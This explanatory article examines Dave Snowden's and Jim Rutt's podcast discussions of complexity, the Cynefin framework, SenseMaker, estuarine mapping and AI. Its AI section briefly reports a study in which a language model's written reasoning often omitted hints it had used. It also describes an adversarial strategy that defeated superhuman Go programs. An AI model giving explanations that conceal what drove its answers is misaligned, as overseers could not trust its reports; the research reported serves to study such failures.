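# Dave Snowden and Jim Rutt on complexity and artificial intelligence

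## Who are Snowden and Rutt, and what do they mean by complexity?

Dave Snowden (born 1954) is a Welsh management consultant who created Cynefin, a framework for identifying what kind of situation one is in before choosing how to act. Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive who later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for the study of complex systems. Snowden was a guest on Rutt's podcast in 2019 and again in 2023. They talked mostly about complexity: why some systems, such as an economy, are hard to predict however much one knows about their parts, and how people should make decisions within them. They also discussed artificial intelligence briefly both times.

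### Two careers and two conversations

Snowden studied philosophy at Lancaster University and joined IBM when it bought his employer, Data Sciences, in 1996. There he worked in knowledge management, which tries to retain what an organisation's people know and get it to whoever needs it. Rutt remembered the field as a product that consultants had oversold. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11*, Snowden replied that it had two camps. One wanted to write knowledge down and load it into databases. The other, which included him and Laurence Prusak, held that supporting decisions requires first understanding how people make them. He moved from there into narrative and complexity theory, and then worked on spotting weak signals for DARPA, the American defence research agency, before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

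Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in, a Welsh word meaning roughly "habitat") began at IBM in 1999. Snowden and Cynthia Kurtz, an IBM researcher, described it in detail in 2003. Snowden's 2007 article with Mary Boone in the *Harvard Business Review* brought it to a wide audience. He left IBM in 2004 and founded the consultancy that is now The Cynefin Company. It sells work based on his ideas, including SenseMaker, his software for collecting people's accounts of their experiences. On the podcast, he was therefore describing his own products as well as his theories.

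Rutt began reading about complexity around 1996, when he was a technology executive at Thomson Corporation (now Thomson Reuters), and began applying it to the company's acquisitions, which numbered about 80 a year. He pictured the market as a "fitness landscape", a terrain in which height represents how well a company with given features would do. Every firm tries to climb, and each firm's moves change the terrain for the others. He thought his competitors were planning as if the terrain were fixed.

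Rutt became chief executive of Network Solutions, the internet domain-name company, in 1999 and negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign, according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*. From 2002 to 2004 he was researcher in residence at the Santa Fe Institute, where he studied financial markets, simulated societies and evolutionary AI, and in 2010 he became its chairman. He had begun experimenting with AI in 2001. He told Snowden on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023 that he encoded neural networks into genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with some random mutation. Rutt's candidates were neural networks, which improved through selection. He brought this up because Snowden had just mentioned using genetic algorithms to choose between neural networks.

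The Jim Rutt Show's *EP11 Dave Snowden and Systems Thinking* (2019) came out on 9 September and ran for about 74 minutes. More than a third of the episode covered Cynefin and the difference between complicated and complex systems, and nine minutes covered AI and included some rude remarks about Noam Chomsky's linguistics. The rest dealt with simulation, advice for managers, SenseMaker and the state of social science. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 184 Dave Snowden on Managing Complexity in Times of Crisis* (2023) followed on 18 April and ran for almost 88 minutes. It started with a field guide for decision-makers that Snowden had co-written during the COVID-19 pandemic and ended with estuarine mapping, his newer method for making strategy. Large language models and the ethics of the people who build them are two of the 37 topics in the episode's summary and took up a few minutes.

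Snowden does not appear in The Jim Rutt Show's episode list for May 2025 to June 2026. The Whirl announced in *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026) that Rutt had died at home on 27 May 2026. Rowson, who appeared on the show four times, recalled in *howdy on the other side* (2026) that Rutt prepared thoroughly and was both deeply sceptical and curious about other people's worldviews. This fits how Rutt treated Snowden. He shared most of Snowden's outlook but kept questioning the details.

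### Complicated and complex

People can take a complicated system apart, understand it piece by piece and put it back together. In a complex system, behaviour comes from shifting interactions among the parts, and nobody can specify the outcome in advance. Snowden borrowed his favourite illustration from the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who said that an aircraft is complicated and a mayonnaise is complex. Mechanics can strip an aircraft and rebuild it, but nobody can separate mayonnaise back into egg and oil.

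Rutt's examples were a lawnmower engine and a living cell, and he explained why they differ. The engine works entirely because of its design, meaning the shapes of the parts and how they fit together, and that design survives when somebody takes the engine apart. A cell depends heavily on reactions already under way, and taking the cell apart stops them, so a heap of all its chemicals in the right amounts is not a cell. A government likewise could not halt an economy and later restart it where it left off.

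Mayonnaise illustrates only part of this, because it does not adapt. In 2019 Rutt had suggested a further test, that the parts of a complicated system do not work out how to thwart it. A carburettor will never develop better and better ways to keep the engine from running, but a business competitor may develop better and better ways to thwart its rivals. Snowden agreed and added that in a complex adaptive system, something beneficial one day may not be the next.

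Complicated and complex systems can also contain each other. Rutt's example was a 1950s assembly-line factory, which is complicated in the way an engine is, but makes sense only within a complex market of suppliers, customers and rivals. Snowden thought this was self-evident, and added that pockets of complexity can also exist inside a rigid political order.

### The Cynefin framework

Management theory had mostly assumed that every system would prove to be of the complicated kind if studied closely enough. In *The new dynamics of strategy*, a summary of the 2003 paper, Colyer lists three assumptions that Kurtz and Snowden wanted to apply only where they hold: that causes in human affairs can be discovered, that people choose rationally, and that anyone who acquires a capability intends to use it.

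Cynefin sorts situations by their constraints, meaning anything that limits or channels behaviour. Governing constraints fix what happens, while enabling constraints connect things and leave room for novelty. Snowden credits this distinction to the philosopher Alicia Juarrero. He recognises ordered, complex and chaotic systems, and he insists that the change from one to another is abrupt, as when ice melts. Cynefin then splits order into two domains and adds a central one for people who do not know which domain they are in.

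For example, a hospital might find that its nurses are giving patients the wrong dose of a drug more often than they did last year, and its managers would have to decide what to do.

In the **clear** domain, the constraints are rigid and anyone can see what causes what. Snowden's example is driving on the left in Britain and on the right in America. The order of action is sense, categorise, respond, which means gathering the facts, recognising the type of case and applying the rule. If the errors happen because staff skip the barcode check on patients' wristbands, the hospital already has a single best practice and only needs to enforce it.

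The **complicated** domain also has right answers, but finding them takes expertise. Constraints still govern, but more loosely, because experts need some latitude. People sense, analyse and then respond, which leads to good practice, and there may be several acceptable versions of it. If the infusion pumps are at fault, an engineer can open one up and find out why.

Suppose, though, that the pumps are sound and the staff follow the rules. The head nurse blames interruptions during the drug round, and the pharmacist blames packaging that looks alike. A manager thinks nurses who fear blame are hiding their near misses, so nobody learns from them. The records give some support to each explanation. This problem is in the **complex** domain by a test Snowden gave on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, because the evidence supports conflicting ideas about what to do and nobody can settle the matter in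 the time available. In this domain, the constraints are enabling, everything connects with everything else in ways that people only partly know, and the order of action is probe, sense, respond.

Snowden would stop the argument and try all three ideas at once. He would test each coherent idea, meaning one that fits the known facts, with a small experiment that is safe to fail. One ward bans interruptions during the round, a second repackages its drugs, and a third lets nurses report near misses anonymously. A failed experiment inconveniences one ward for a few weeks. The managers watch, extend what seems to help and drop what does not. Nobody has to win the argument first, which is why Snowden also recommends the method for resolving conflicts. Because the wards talk to one another, the experiments change the hospital while they run, and Snowden expects a solution to emerge from that change.

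The **chaotic** domain has no effective constraints, and the order of action is act, sense, respond. If a contaminated batch of a drug is making patients ill, the hospital withdraws the drug from every ward and investigates afterwards. The aim is to create enough constraint for other methods to become usable. Snowden holds that chaos among people is always temporary because they form new constraints so quickly, and he and Rutt agreed that even the attacks of 2001 produced only a brief period of it. An organisation can also cause its own chaos by constraining people too much. Snowden recalled that IBM's expenses system was so strict that staff claimed taxi fares to pay for food for colleagues working late. With enough such rules, the system breaks. Cynefin diagrams show this as a fold between the clear and chaotic domains, a cliff edge that Snowden named after the work of the mathematician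 René Thom.

Some of Snowden's terms changed between the two conversations. He called the first domain "obvious" in 2019 and "clear" by 2023, which seems to be a change of label only. The centre changed more. In 2019 it was "disorder", the state of not knowing which domain one is in, and the danger was that people would act from habit. A born bureaucrat would impose rules even where they do not fit, and an enthusiast for emergence would withhold rules even when they were appropriate. By 2023 Snowden called the centre "aporetic", from a Greek word for being at a loss, and compared it to the triple point of a substance, at which solid, liquid and gas coexist. An aporetic question is one that people can answer only by thinking about it differently. Snowden had already allowed in 2019 that someone might enter disorder on purpose, and by 2023 he was telling leaders to put people into that state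 before doing anything else in a crisis.

*Systems Concepts in Action* (2010), by Bob Williams and Richard Hummelbrunner, takes up critics' complaint that Cynefin terms such as "known", "knowable", "sense" and "categorise" are ambiguous. This matters because the framework advises people to identify the domain first and then pick the method. If the head nurse considers the cause of the errors knowable and the manager does not, they will use Cynefin to choose different methods. In a 2024 blog post, Snowden admitted that he may have been overconfident in thinking his use of another term, "chaos", was clear, and he separated several meanings of the word.

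Snowden's test for complexity has a related problem. It depends on the evidence available and the time left, so a pilot with two rival explanations for an engine fault and ten minutes to choose between them would be facing a complex situation, even though an aircraft is his standard example of a complicated thing. This leaves unclear whether complexity is a property of the system or of what somebody knows about it.

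### Do complex systems have causes?

Snowden and Rutt came close to that question on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, without settling it. Snowden said that a complex system has "no linear material causality". He then went further and said that it has dispositions, meaning tendencies to go one way rather than another, but no causality in any meaningful sense. Rutt immediately amended this to say that such a system lacks "easily mapped causality". His example was deterministic chaos. A chaotic system follows exact rules, so the causes exist, but nobody can trace them in practice because differences too small to measure grow until they ruin any forecast.

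Snowden's illustrations fit Rutt's version better. He described iron discs lying among several magnets. He could predict what the discs would do if one or two magnets changed, but not three. He likened this to the three-body problem in astronomy, which is to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity. But in both examples a physicist can write down the forces that cause the motion, even though the prediction fails. He also mentioned superconductivity, which nobody could predict from the behaviour of single electrons. But after its discovery by experiment in 1911, physicists did explain it in 1957, by the way electrons interact.

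His case is stronger for people, because staff who learn what a manager is up to behave differently the next time, so the same action may not bring the same result. The 2003 paper made a similar but more careful claim, which it called "retrospective coherence". As Colyer explains it, people can perceive a pattern in a complex system but cannot predict it. Once the pattern has settled, the path that led there looks logical, but so would many paths that the system did not take. A manager who copies last year's success may therefore copy the wrong parts of it. That is a good reason to distrust stories about causes, but it does not show that there were no causes. A disposition also sounds like a causal idea, since calling a glass fragile means that a knock will probably break it.

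Rutt had made a different argument in 2019, based on downward causality, the influence of a whole on its parts. He argued that the chemistry inside a cell has to support a living body from second to second, which limits what the chemicals can do so sharply that an observer can infer a good deal about them. Snowden replied that this inference does not extend to human systems, where constraints at many levels make behaviour far less predictable.

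The difference matters once the hospital wants to know what worked. Suppose errors fall by a third after the three experiments. On Rutt's view, the ban on interruptions contributed some amount, which the hospital could estimate by introducing the ban on randomly chosen wards across many hospitals and comparing them with the rest. Medical researchers routinely test drugs this way. The human body is complex by either man's definition, and a trial can still measure a drug's average effect without anyone tracing every step of how it works. On Snowden's stronger view, the question of how much the ban contributed has no answer, and the managers can only watch which way the hospital is heading and nudge it again.

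The record of such trials counts heavily against the stronger view, but Cynefin does not depend on that view. Probing a complex situation with small parallel experiments makes sense as long as the same action does not reliably give the same result, and Rutt never disputed that.

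## How do Snowden's methods work, and what did Rutt question?

Under Snowden's Cynefin framework, managers in complex situations should run several small experiments at once. Snowden offers SenseMaker to help them notice what is changing and estuarine mapping to help them decide what to try. Rutt liked both methods and mostly questioned the theory behind them.

### SenseMaker

People use the SenseMaker software to interpret the stories they tell. Snowden explained it on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019 by complaining about IBM's staff surveys. In a typical question, employees rated from zero to ten how regularly their manager consulted them, and everybody knew which answer the company wanted.

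A SenseMaker project starts with an open question. One of Snowden's examples asks employees what story they would tell their best friend if that friend were offered a job at their workplace. The employee types or records a short story, or takes a picture. The employee then places a dot in a triangle whose corners describe the manager's behaviour in the story as altruistic, assertive or analytical, putting it nearer to whichever fits better. All three are compliments, so the employee cannot tell which answer the company would like and has to think. The Cynefin Company's *Whose voice?* requires the labels to be all positive or all negative, and lets people withhold the story and submit only the dots.

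Each dot becomes three percentages that add up to 100. A dot close to the altruistic corner might score 70% altruistic, 20% assertive and 10% analytical. Six triangles therefore give the 18 values per story that Snowden cited. But the third percentage can always be calculated from the other two, so each triangle supplies only two independent values, and six supply 12.

One share can grow only if another shrinks. In *Making Sense of Complexity*, a guide for researchers that Snowden co-wrote, Van der Merwe and colleagues (2019) warn that this produces negative correlations. Even if employees placed their dots at random, any two corners would have a correlation of about −0.5. An analyst might mistake this arithmetic effect for evidence that assertive managers are less altruistic.

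The dots also record proportions, not amounts, so a dot anywhere in the triangle doesn't show how much of each quality a manager has. For example, a manager with plenty of all three qualities and a manager with almost none would both get a dot in the centre. The Cynefin Company's blog post *the new luddites*, written to answer critics, accepts this point about the centre and suggests a follow-up question to separate the two cases.

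The software plots the dots from all the stories together. A cluster of dots means that many people see their experience in a similar way, and a few dots far from the rest mark an unusual view. Snowden called these maps fitness landscapes but said he preferred "narrative landscapes". That name suits them better because they show how people see things, and a popular view isn't necessarily a successful one. In the landscape that Rutt used for acquisitions, height stood for how well a company would do.

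Analysts study the pattern first, then read the stories to learn what it means. Then they ask what would produce more stories like these and fewer like those. Snowden likes this question because a president, a district council and a head teacher can each answer it from the same data, for the things they can change. He also finds the question less threatening. In his experience, medical staff become defensive when asked how to improve patient safety, but they will discuss how to get more stories of one kind.

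Rutt asked how an organisation can encourage dissent without being overwhelmed by cranks. Snowden said he shows the whole workforce the same situation, has everyone interpret it within an hour without conferring, and looks for clusters of minority views. There might be 15 or 16, and each cluster gets money for a small experiment. He treated clustering as a measure of coherence. A few minutes earlier, however, he had called creationism incoherent because it conflicts with the facts, and a workforce with 30 creationists would presumably produce a tight cluster. The experiments therefore have to test whether the views in a cluster are any good.

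Snowden insists that people interpret their own stories, and The Cynefin Company gives several reasons. Experts label stories differently from the people who told them, and cannot keep up with thousands of stories. Managers have learned to ignore experts whose results they dislike. Algorithms that analyse text work only from the words, so they miss any meaning that isn't in them. The company also argues that people should, on moral grounds, be involved in interpreting what they have said. The argument about speed has weakened because language models can sort stories in bulk, as Rutt suggested to Snowden in 2023, but this doesn't affect the moral argument.

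But tellers are still limited in how they can interpret their stories, because someone else chooses the labels at the triangle's corners. For example, an employee whose story is about a lazy manager has no suitable place to put the dot if the corners are labelled altruistic, assertive and analytical. Letting tellers interpret their own stories removes the bias of an outside interpreter, but the labels still reflect the bias of the person who designed the questions.

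### Journals instead of reports

Snowden applies the same thinking to routine reporting. He told Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023 that he first tried it with the US Army in Afghanistan. Soldiers who kept their field notes up to date no longer had to write a patrol report. He said every soldier complied and the army got better information sooner. People remember an event differently even an hour later, so he wants them to record it as soon as possible. An organisation whose staff already keep journals can also ask them questions quickly in a crisis.

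Rutt readily agreed that companies waste time on reports. He had once told an IT department to stop printing half of a company's 300 regular reports, and he remembered only one complaint. But he worried that people who are good at doing things seldom write about them. Snowden agreed, and said he gives the writing to trainees. By his own account, which is the only evidence given, final-year engineering students had recorded what North Sea oil engineers knew, and junior doctors had kept journals for senior consultants. He added that an engineer explains things to a student at a more useful level than to another engineer.

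### What other users of SenseMaker found

There is more outside evidence about SenseMaker, and it is mixed. *The Triple-S Project SenseMaker® Experience* (Casella, Magara and colleagues, 2014) describes a failed trial. IRC, a water and sanitation organisation based in The Hague, used the software in 2011 and 2012 to monitor rural water services in Ghana and Uganda. The team collected 1,256 stories in Ghana alone, concluded that they had learned nothing new from the patterns, and abandoned the trial.

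They blamed much of this on themselves, because they had no proper sampling plan, collected too few rounds of stories and had too little expertise in monitoring. They also criticised their training and the software, and had understood from Snowden's company, then called Cognitive Edge, that the lack of a sampling plan would not affect the results. The review was not hostile, since one of them had been the trial's lead SenseMaker consultant.

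Some individual stories did make an impression. Water officials in Ghana took offence at a story about a borehole sited at a cemetery, until people from that region confirmed it. A good interviewer might have found that story without using the triangles.

A pilot with farmers in Vietnam's Mekong Delta had a similar result. In *Methodological reflections on the use of SenseMaker® for Impact M&E*, Van Hemelrijck and Goh (2015) report that they learned nothing significantly new from 500 stories, although the farmers ranked their problems differently from how the programme had expected. Goh worked for Cognitive Edge. Programme staff had chosen the farmers, and the researchers had introduced themselves as scientists who wanted to help. Many farmers took part in the hope of training or money. Even when a triangle hides which corner the researcher prefers, a farmer can still choose a story that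 might bring help. In other agricultural projects, farmers who could not read found the triangles intimidating.

The method did better in Lebanon. Bakhache, Michael and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of a SenseMaker® research project among Syrian refugees in Lebanon*, studied child marriage by asking for stories about the lives of Syrian girls rather than asking about marriage directly. Participants marked 23% of the stories as about child marriage. Twelve interviewers collected 1,422 stories in seven weeks, and SenseMaker took up about a tenth of the budget. This is good evidence that the method can gather stories on a sensitive subject quickly, but weaker evidence for the triangles. In a pilot with 28 people, participants tended to place their dots at the extreme edges, perhaps because they treated each triangle as a multiple-choice question.

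Academic users also repeat the claim that people cannot easily give the answer they think the researcher wants. *The association between perceived psychosocial support and resilience among Venezuelan migrant women* describes the method as robust against this bias because the options are all positive, all negative or all neutral. This argument from the design is reasonable, but testing it would mean comparing people's answers with what they really did or thought.

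In a guest post on The Cynefin Company's blog, an evaluator complained that too many published cases amounted to a problem, the use of SenseMaker and a miracle. Organisations have kept using it anyway. CRS's *understanding and assessing resilience* (2025) describes how the aid agency built a tool with SenseMaker to assess farmers' resilience, after other approaches had given mixed results, and tested it in nine case studies. A comparison would be even more useful, with one team using SenseMaker, another using ordinary interviews and a survey, and somebody checking which team made better decisions.

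Van der Merwe and nine colleagues call SenseMaker's numbers indicative at best and advise against using them to infer causes, even though five of the ten had a commercial interest in the tool. Rutt endorsed it in principle after about three hours of reading and thought it might replace political polling. The sampling problems in Africa and Vietnam make that doubtful, because a poll's accuracy depends on its sample.

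### Estuarine mapping

Snowden criticized ordinary strategic planning, in which executives decide where the company should be in three or five years and then work out how to get there. He wondered why American companies had adopted the planning cycle of Soviet Russia. His alternative, estuarine mapping, starts with what exists now and how hard each part would be to change. It is named after river estuaries, where granite cliffs hardly move but sandbanks can shift daily.

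According to the Cynefin wiki's *Estuarine framework*, a group first lists everything that shapes the situation, including constraints, people and anything that reliably turns one thing into another. It then places each item on a grid according to the energy (effort, money and attention) and the time needed to change it. Time has its own axis because money cannot always buy speed. Rutt's example was pregnancy, and Snowden's was London taxi drivers, who need about two and a half years to learn the streets. The group judges how hard each item would be for it to change, whether or not it wants that change. If people cannot agree where an item belongs, they split it into smaller items until they can.

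Next, the group draws a "counterfactual line" across the top right corner, where change would take the most energy and time, and treats everything beyond it as unchangeable for now. A second line marks off items that this group cannot change but somebody else could. A third encloses the bottom left corner, where change is very easy. According to the wiki, items in this corner are a warning, because something easy to change is also easy to lose, although most planners would start with them.

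Here is an invented example. The hospital from the Cynefin discussion wants to reduce drug errors, and a ward team lists "blame culture" as one of the causes. The manager thinks she can change it in a month, and the nurses think nobody ever will. They split it into the incident form, which asks for the nurse's name, and the memory of a colleague who lost her job after reporting a mistake. Now they can agree on both. Part of their map might look like this:

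| Item | Energy to change | Time to change | Where it falls | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rules on storing opioids | Very high | Years | Beyond the counterfactual line | Work within them |
| Drug packaging that looks alike | High for the ward | Months | Somebody else could change it | Ask the purchasing department to switch supplier |
| Memory of the colleague who lost her job | High | A year or more | The ward can change it | Senior nurses discuss their own past mistakes |
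| Incident form that asks for a name | Low | Weeks | The ward can change it | Make the name optional |
| One experienced nurse's habit of checking juniors' doses | Very low | Days | Too easy to change | Write the check into the rota |

A real session might produce 50 or 60 small actions. Many of them change how much effort something takes and leave the choice to people. Snowden says life gets easier when virtue takes less energy than sin. For example, if reporting a near miss takes one minute instead of ten, more nurses will probably do it.

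Snowden's main example was a large carmaker that was planning for electric charging. Four groups within it had been fighting, he said, but after the mapping they agreed on about 20 projects that nobody would have proposed at the start. Nobody had to commit to a particular end result. This is a plausible way to reduce conflict, because people who disagree about the future of charging may still agree that a permit takes too long. But some decisions cannot be split into smaller ones. If two groups wanted incompatible plugs, the company would eventually have to choose one.

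The evidence for this case is Snowden's own account. He reported agreement but did not say whether the projects worked. He was also still changing the method. In a post for The Cynefin Company, he said he expected additions every month or so for a couple of years, which would make it hard to evaluate a fixed version.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals who follow rules and interact. Snowden said in 2019 that such models are useful when each individual has a single identity and follows rules. He argued that real people have several identities and act on patterns they recognise, so a model can offer clues about a human system but cannot predict it. He thought many simulations reproduced the past well but predicted the future badly.

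Rutt agreed that nobody should treat a single simulation as a forecast. He was interested in running a simulation many times, because the spread of results shows whether extreme outcomes are negligible or common enough to plan for. He recalled a financial executive who excused himself after the 2008 crisis by calling it a "16 sigma" event, meaning one so far from the average that it should practically never happen. Rutt thought a more suitable distribution would have put it at roughly once a century.

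For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors, each with a 5% chance of withdrawing their money. If they decide independently, about 50 will withdraw, and the number will almost never pass 100. If they all copy one another, the average over many simulations is still 50, but in one simulation out of 20 all 1,000 withdraw and the bank fails.

Snowden accepted the distinction between the two kinds of risk but did not accept the use of simulated people. When he said in 2023 that humans do not behave like termites, Rutt answered that a modeller can build agents that adapt and develop something like attitudes. Snowden pointed to the words "something like" and said that he uses the human agents themselves.

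That works for finding out what depositors think today. It does not answer Rutt's point about the spread of outcomes, because nobody can put the same depositors through 10,000 crises. The bank example also shows why Snowden is wary. The modeller decided how much the depositors copy one another, and that decision determined whether the bank could fail. Stories from real depositors might help a modeller choose a realistic figure, so the two methods could work together.

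### How much detail is enough?

Snowden often says that people should store knowledge at the right level of detail so they can recombine it when something unexpected happens. Rutt called this hugely important but hard to understand, and asked how anyone knows which level is right. Snowden answered that, as in estuarine mapping, people should keep splitting an item until they agree where it belongs.

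He also gave the example of the microwave oven, which began when an engineer working on radar noticed that a chocolate bar had melted in his pocket. The useful unit was the magnetron, the part that generates the microwaves, not the whole radar set. This is exaptation, the new use of something that evolved or was made for another purpose. Snowden had tried to produce it deliberately for a lighting company. His team collected 3,000 or 4,000 customer stories, had engineers describe the company's technologies in the same abstract terms, and looked for matches between the two. By his account, a light designed for urine-soaked stadium staircases became a colour-changing plastic rock for swimming pools, and the project led to two new businesses.

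The splitting rule is practical, but agreement doesn't prove that the level is right. If everyone on the ward wrongly believes that the drug packaging is fine, nobody will argue about it or split it. Comparing maps from different groups, as the Cynefin wiki suggests, would catch some of these mistakes. The magnetron is a less helpful guide because people could identify it as the right unit only after somebody had found the new use.

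### Is constructor theory more than a metaphor?

Constructor theory is an approach to physics that David Deutsch proposed and developed with Chiara Marletto. It states the laws of nature in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A constructor causes a transformation and can then do so again, like a chemical catalyst. According to The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s 2023 2 of 2* (2023), Snowden had been experimenting with these ideas since 2015. Estuarine mapping takes its constructors and its counterfactual line from them.

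Rutt knew the physics but could not at first see how it applied to the grid, even as an analogy. Snowden said that in human systems a constructor can change while it does its work, and that what is impossible depends partly on how people feel. Rutt called this a big metaphorical jump, because the physics deals with things that are literally impossible. Snowden replied that the stories people share can make some changes truly impossible for them. He said he credited Deutsch as a source but did not claim to apply the theory itself to society.

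Rutt was right about the jump. The Cynefin wiki recommends marking the counterfactual line with ribbon or string so that the group can move it after negotiation, but negotiation cannot change what is physically impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. A constructor that changes as it works also fails Deutsch's definition, which requires it to be able to do the same thing again. Snowden has borrowed from physics the useful habit of asking what cannot happen before asking what should. But the hospital team could draw the same grid and choose the same actions without having heard of Deutsch, so the success of the physics would not be evidence for the method.

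## Can AI match human judgement?

In 2019, Snowden and Rutt agreed that people could combine knowledge from different fields far better than any AI system. Snowden thought this gap would remain unless engineers built "sense" and abstraction into machines, and he saw no sign of that. Rutt thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, was quite likely, though not certain, to arrive within 50 years.

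### Why Snowden expected the gap to last

Snowden argued on The Jim Rutt Show that music and art came before language in human evolution, so language grew out of abstraction. Abstraction lets people stop thinking about what a thing is for and notice what else it could do, which speeds up exaptation. The engineer with the melted chocolate bar had to stop thinking of the magnetron as a radar part. Snowden also said that abstraction increases empathy, and that parables guide people better than lists of values, partly because they show what not to do. He concluded that people who appreciate beauty make better decisions, and that engineers who ignore aesthetics will never build an AI system that helps much.

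Rutt had never heard this argument and wondered whether aesthetics was just one part of a broader ability to think in abstractions and metaphors. Snowden agreed. The argument is easier to defend in this form because it no longer depends on art having come before language, which nobody can establish, since speech leaves no fossils. But if abstraction is what matters, a machine might acquire it without any feeling for art.

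Snowden also warned that AI might overtake people anyway, because organisations were reducing human thinking to rigid procedures, and AI will always be better at those. If a hospital tells its nurses to fill in a 20-question form instead of assessing new patients in their own way, software might soon match the nurses, but only because the hospital no longer uses the rest of what they know. Snowden made the same complaint in a later interview, OrgDev with Distinction's *Understanding Complexity with Dave Snowden*. He said big consultancies had spent decades reworking old documents for new clients at huge margins, and that AI can do that better.

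### Symbolic AI and deep learning

Rutt complained that much of the public thought AI meant deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn patterns from data. He had more hope for symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit symbols and rules that people can read. He mentioned Gary Marcus, Ben Goertzel and Josh Tenenbaum as researchers with more abstract and transparent approaches, which he expected to go further than deep learning. Snowden agreed.

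So far they have been wrong about this. Deep learning produced the large language models that now write software and prove theorems, and no purely symbolic system comes close to matching them. Symbolic methods have worked well in combination with neural networks, though. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and a conventional search to look ahead. Language models now write mathematical proofs that Lean, a symbolic program, checks step by step.

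Both men also wanted AI whose reasoning people could trace. Snowden, who had worked in decision support for most of his career, said black boxes generally fail when the political stakes are high. Rutt said a symbolic system could show its reasoning at any level of detail or even write an explanation of it, which neural networks could not yet do.

Language models now write explanations for their answers, but these can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Lean avoids this problem in mathematics by checking the proof itself, which can be sound however the model came up with it, but no program can do the same for a decision to close a hospital ward.

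### What they got right and wrong about Go

Rutt said that a computer needed hundreds of billions of games to learn Go well, while a top chess player might play only 30,000 games in a lifetime. His figure for Go was thousands of times too high. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version played 29 million games in 40 days. Rutt was still right that people learn from far fewer games, since 4.9 million is more than 160 times his figure for a chess player's lifetime.

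He also said that AlphaGo worked on only one size of board and got much worse if the size changed by even one line. AlphaGo was built for the standard 19-by-19 board, but a Go program could be trained to play on several sizes. About six months before the episode came out, David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) described one called KataGo. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19 and also varied some of the rules.

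Snowden claimed that changing a rule would defeat Google's program, whereas a person would adapt instantly. The Go program KataGo could handle different rules because it had been trained on them. That doesn't show that it could adapt to unfamiliar rules, so Snowden may still have been right about those.

Better evidence for his view came later, from a game with the ordinary rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used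 it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A person who understands that surrounded stones are in danger can see that this also applies to a ring of stones. KataGo had played millions of games without learning the idea that generally. Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of fixing the weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers beat all of them. A program can therefore play better than any human and still lack an abstraction that a beginner has.

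### Alerts instead of predictions

Snowden does use AI. He told Rutt that nobody can predict a terrorist attack, but that software can put people on heightened alert when one is more likely. He had worked on this for DARPA and by 2019 was adapting it to detect abuse in care homes for the elderly.

In a care home, a team using this method might collect past cases of abuse and break each one into small observations that were available beforehand, such as a resident no longer coming to meals or a carer repeatedly asking for the same night shift. People who know care homes would interpret these observations, and an AI system would learn from the results. As staff and visitors recorded new observations, the system would compare them with the old ones. If it found a similar pattern, it would alert a manager, who would go to see what was happening.

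Snowden has suggested several other uses. He told Rutt that an alert could signal when a company should stop exploiting what already works and start exploring alternatives, because executives usually notice too late. In HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, he proposes warning executives that a market may be about to shift, without saying when. On OrgDev with Distinction, he also described a version for safety problems. Engineers who feel something is wrong often keep quiet because they don't want to trigger an investigation and be proved wrong. His system lets them file very small reports, deletes their identities and nearly all the text, and looks for a pattern across many reports.

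These alerts are still modest predictions, and they can be wrong. Suppose abuse is developing in 10 of 1,000 care homes. A system that flags nine of those homes and 5% of the others will produce about 59 alerts, about 50 of them false. That is a good result if an alert leads to a friendly visit, but a terrible one if it leads to staff being suspended. Snowden gave Rutt no figures on how often his alerts were right.

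He did say that executives trust such a system because they help to build its training data, so it isn't a black box to them. But they know only what went into it, not how it weighs one observation against another. The data also includes only abuse that somebody discovered, so the system can't learn from cases that carers hid. These are good reasons to keep human inspectors as well.

### Is abduction beyond machines?

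Since 2023, Snowden has based his case against AI mainly on abduction, which means reasoning from a fact to a plausible explanation of it. The Cynefin Company illustrated the idea in a 2024 blog post with an example about beans. If you know that all the beans in a bag are white, you can deduce that any handful you take from it will be white. If you don't know what is in the bag but draw several white beans from it, you might conclude by induction that the rest are white too. If you find white beans on the table and remember that the bag contains white beans, you might guess by abduction that they came from the bag. The guess may be wrong, but it is sensible to check it.

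A nurse reasons this way if she is surprised to find that most drug errors happen on Thursdays, remembers that a temporary pharmacist works then, and suspects that he labels the drugs differently.

In Amplifying Cognition's *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), Snowden said that people can reason abductively without training data because they aren't calculating probabilities from past events. He considers AI inductive. The 2024 post added that abduction appears to be uniquely human and that a machine version may be impossible. A slide in *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote* (2026) flatly contrasted abductive humans with inductive computers, and Snowden discussed the same contrast on Humanity at Scale's *Sense-Making Through Uncertainty* (2026).

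He also talked about AI for two hours and twenty minutes with Simon Wardley, who invented a method of mapping business strategy. The Lounge hosted the conversation and promised its audience both agreement and disagreement. Gurteen Knowledge Letter's *Issue 307* (2026) recommended the discussion and a shorter video by Snowden, whose title states the milder position that AI can assist human thinking but shouldn't replace human judgement.

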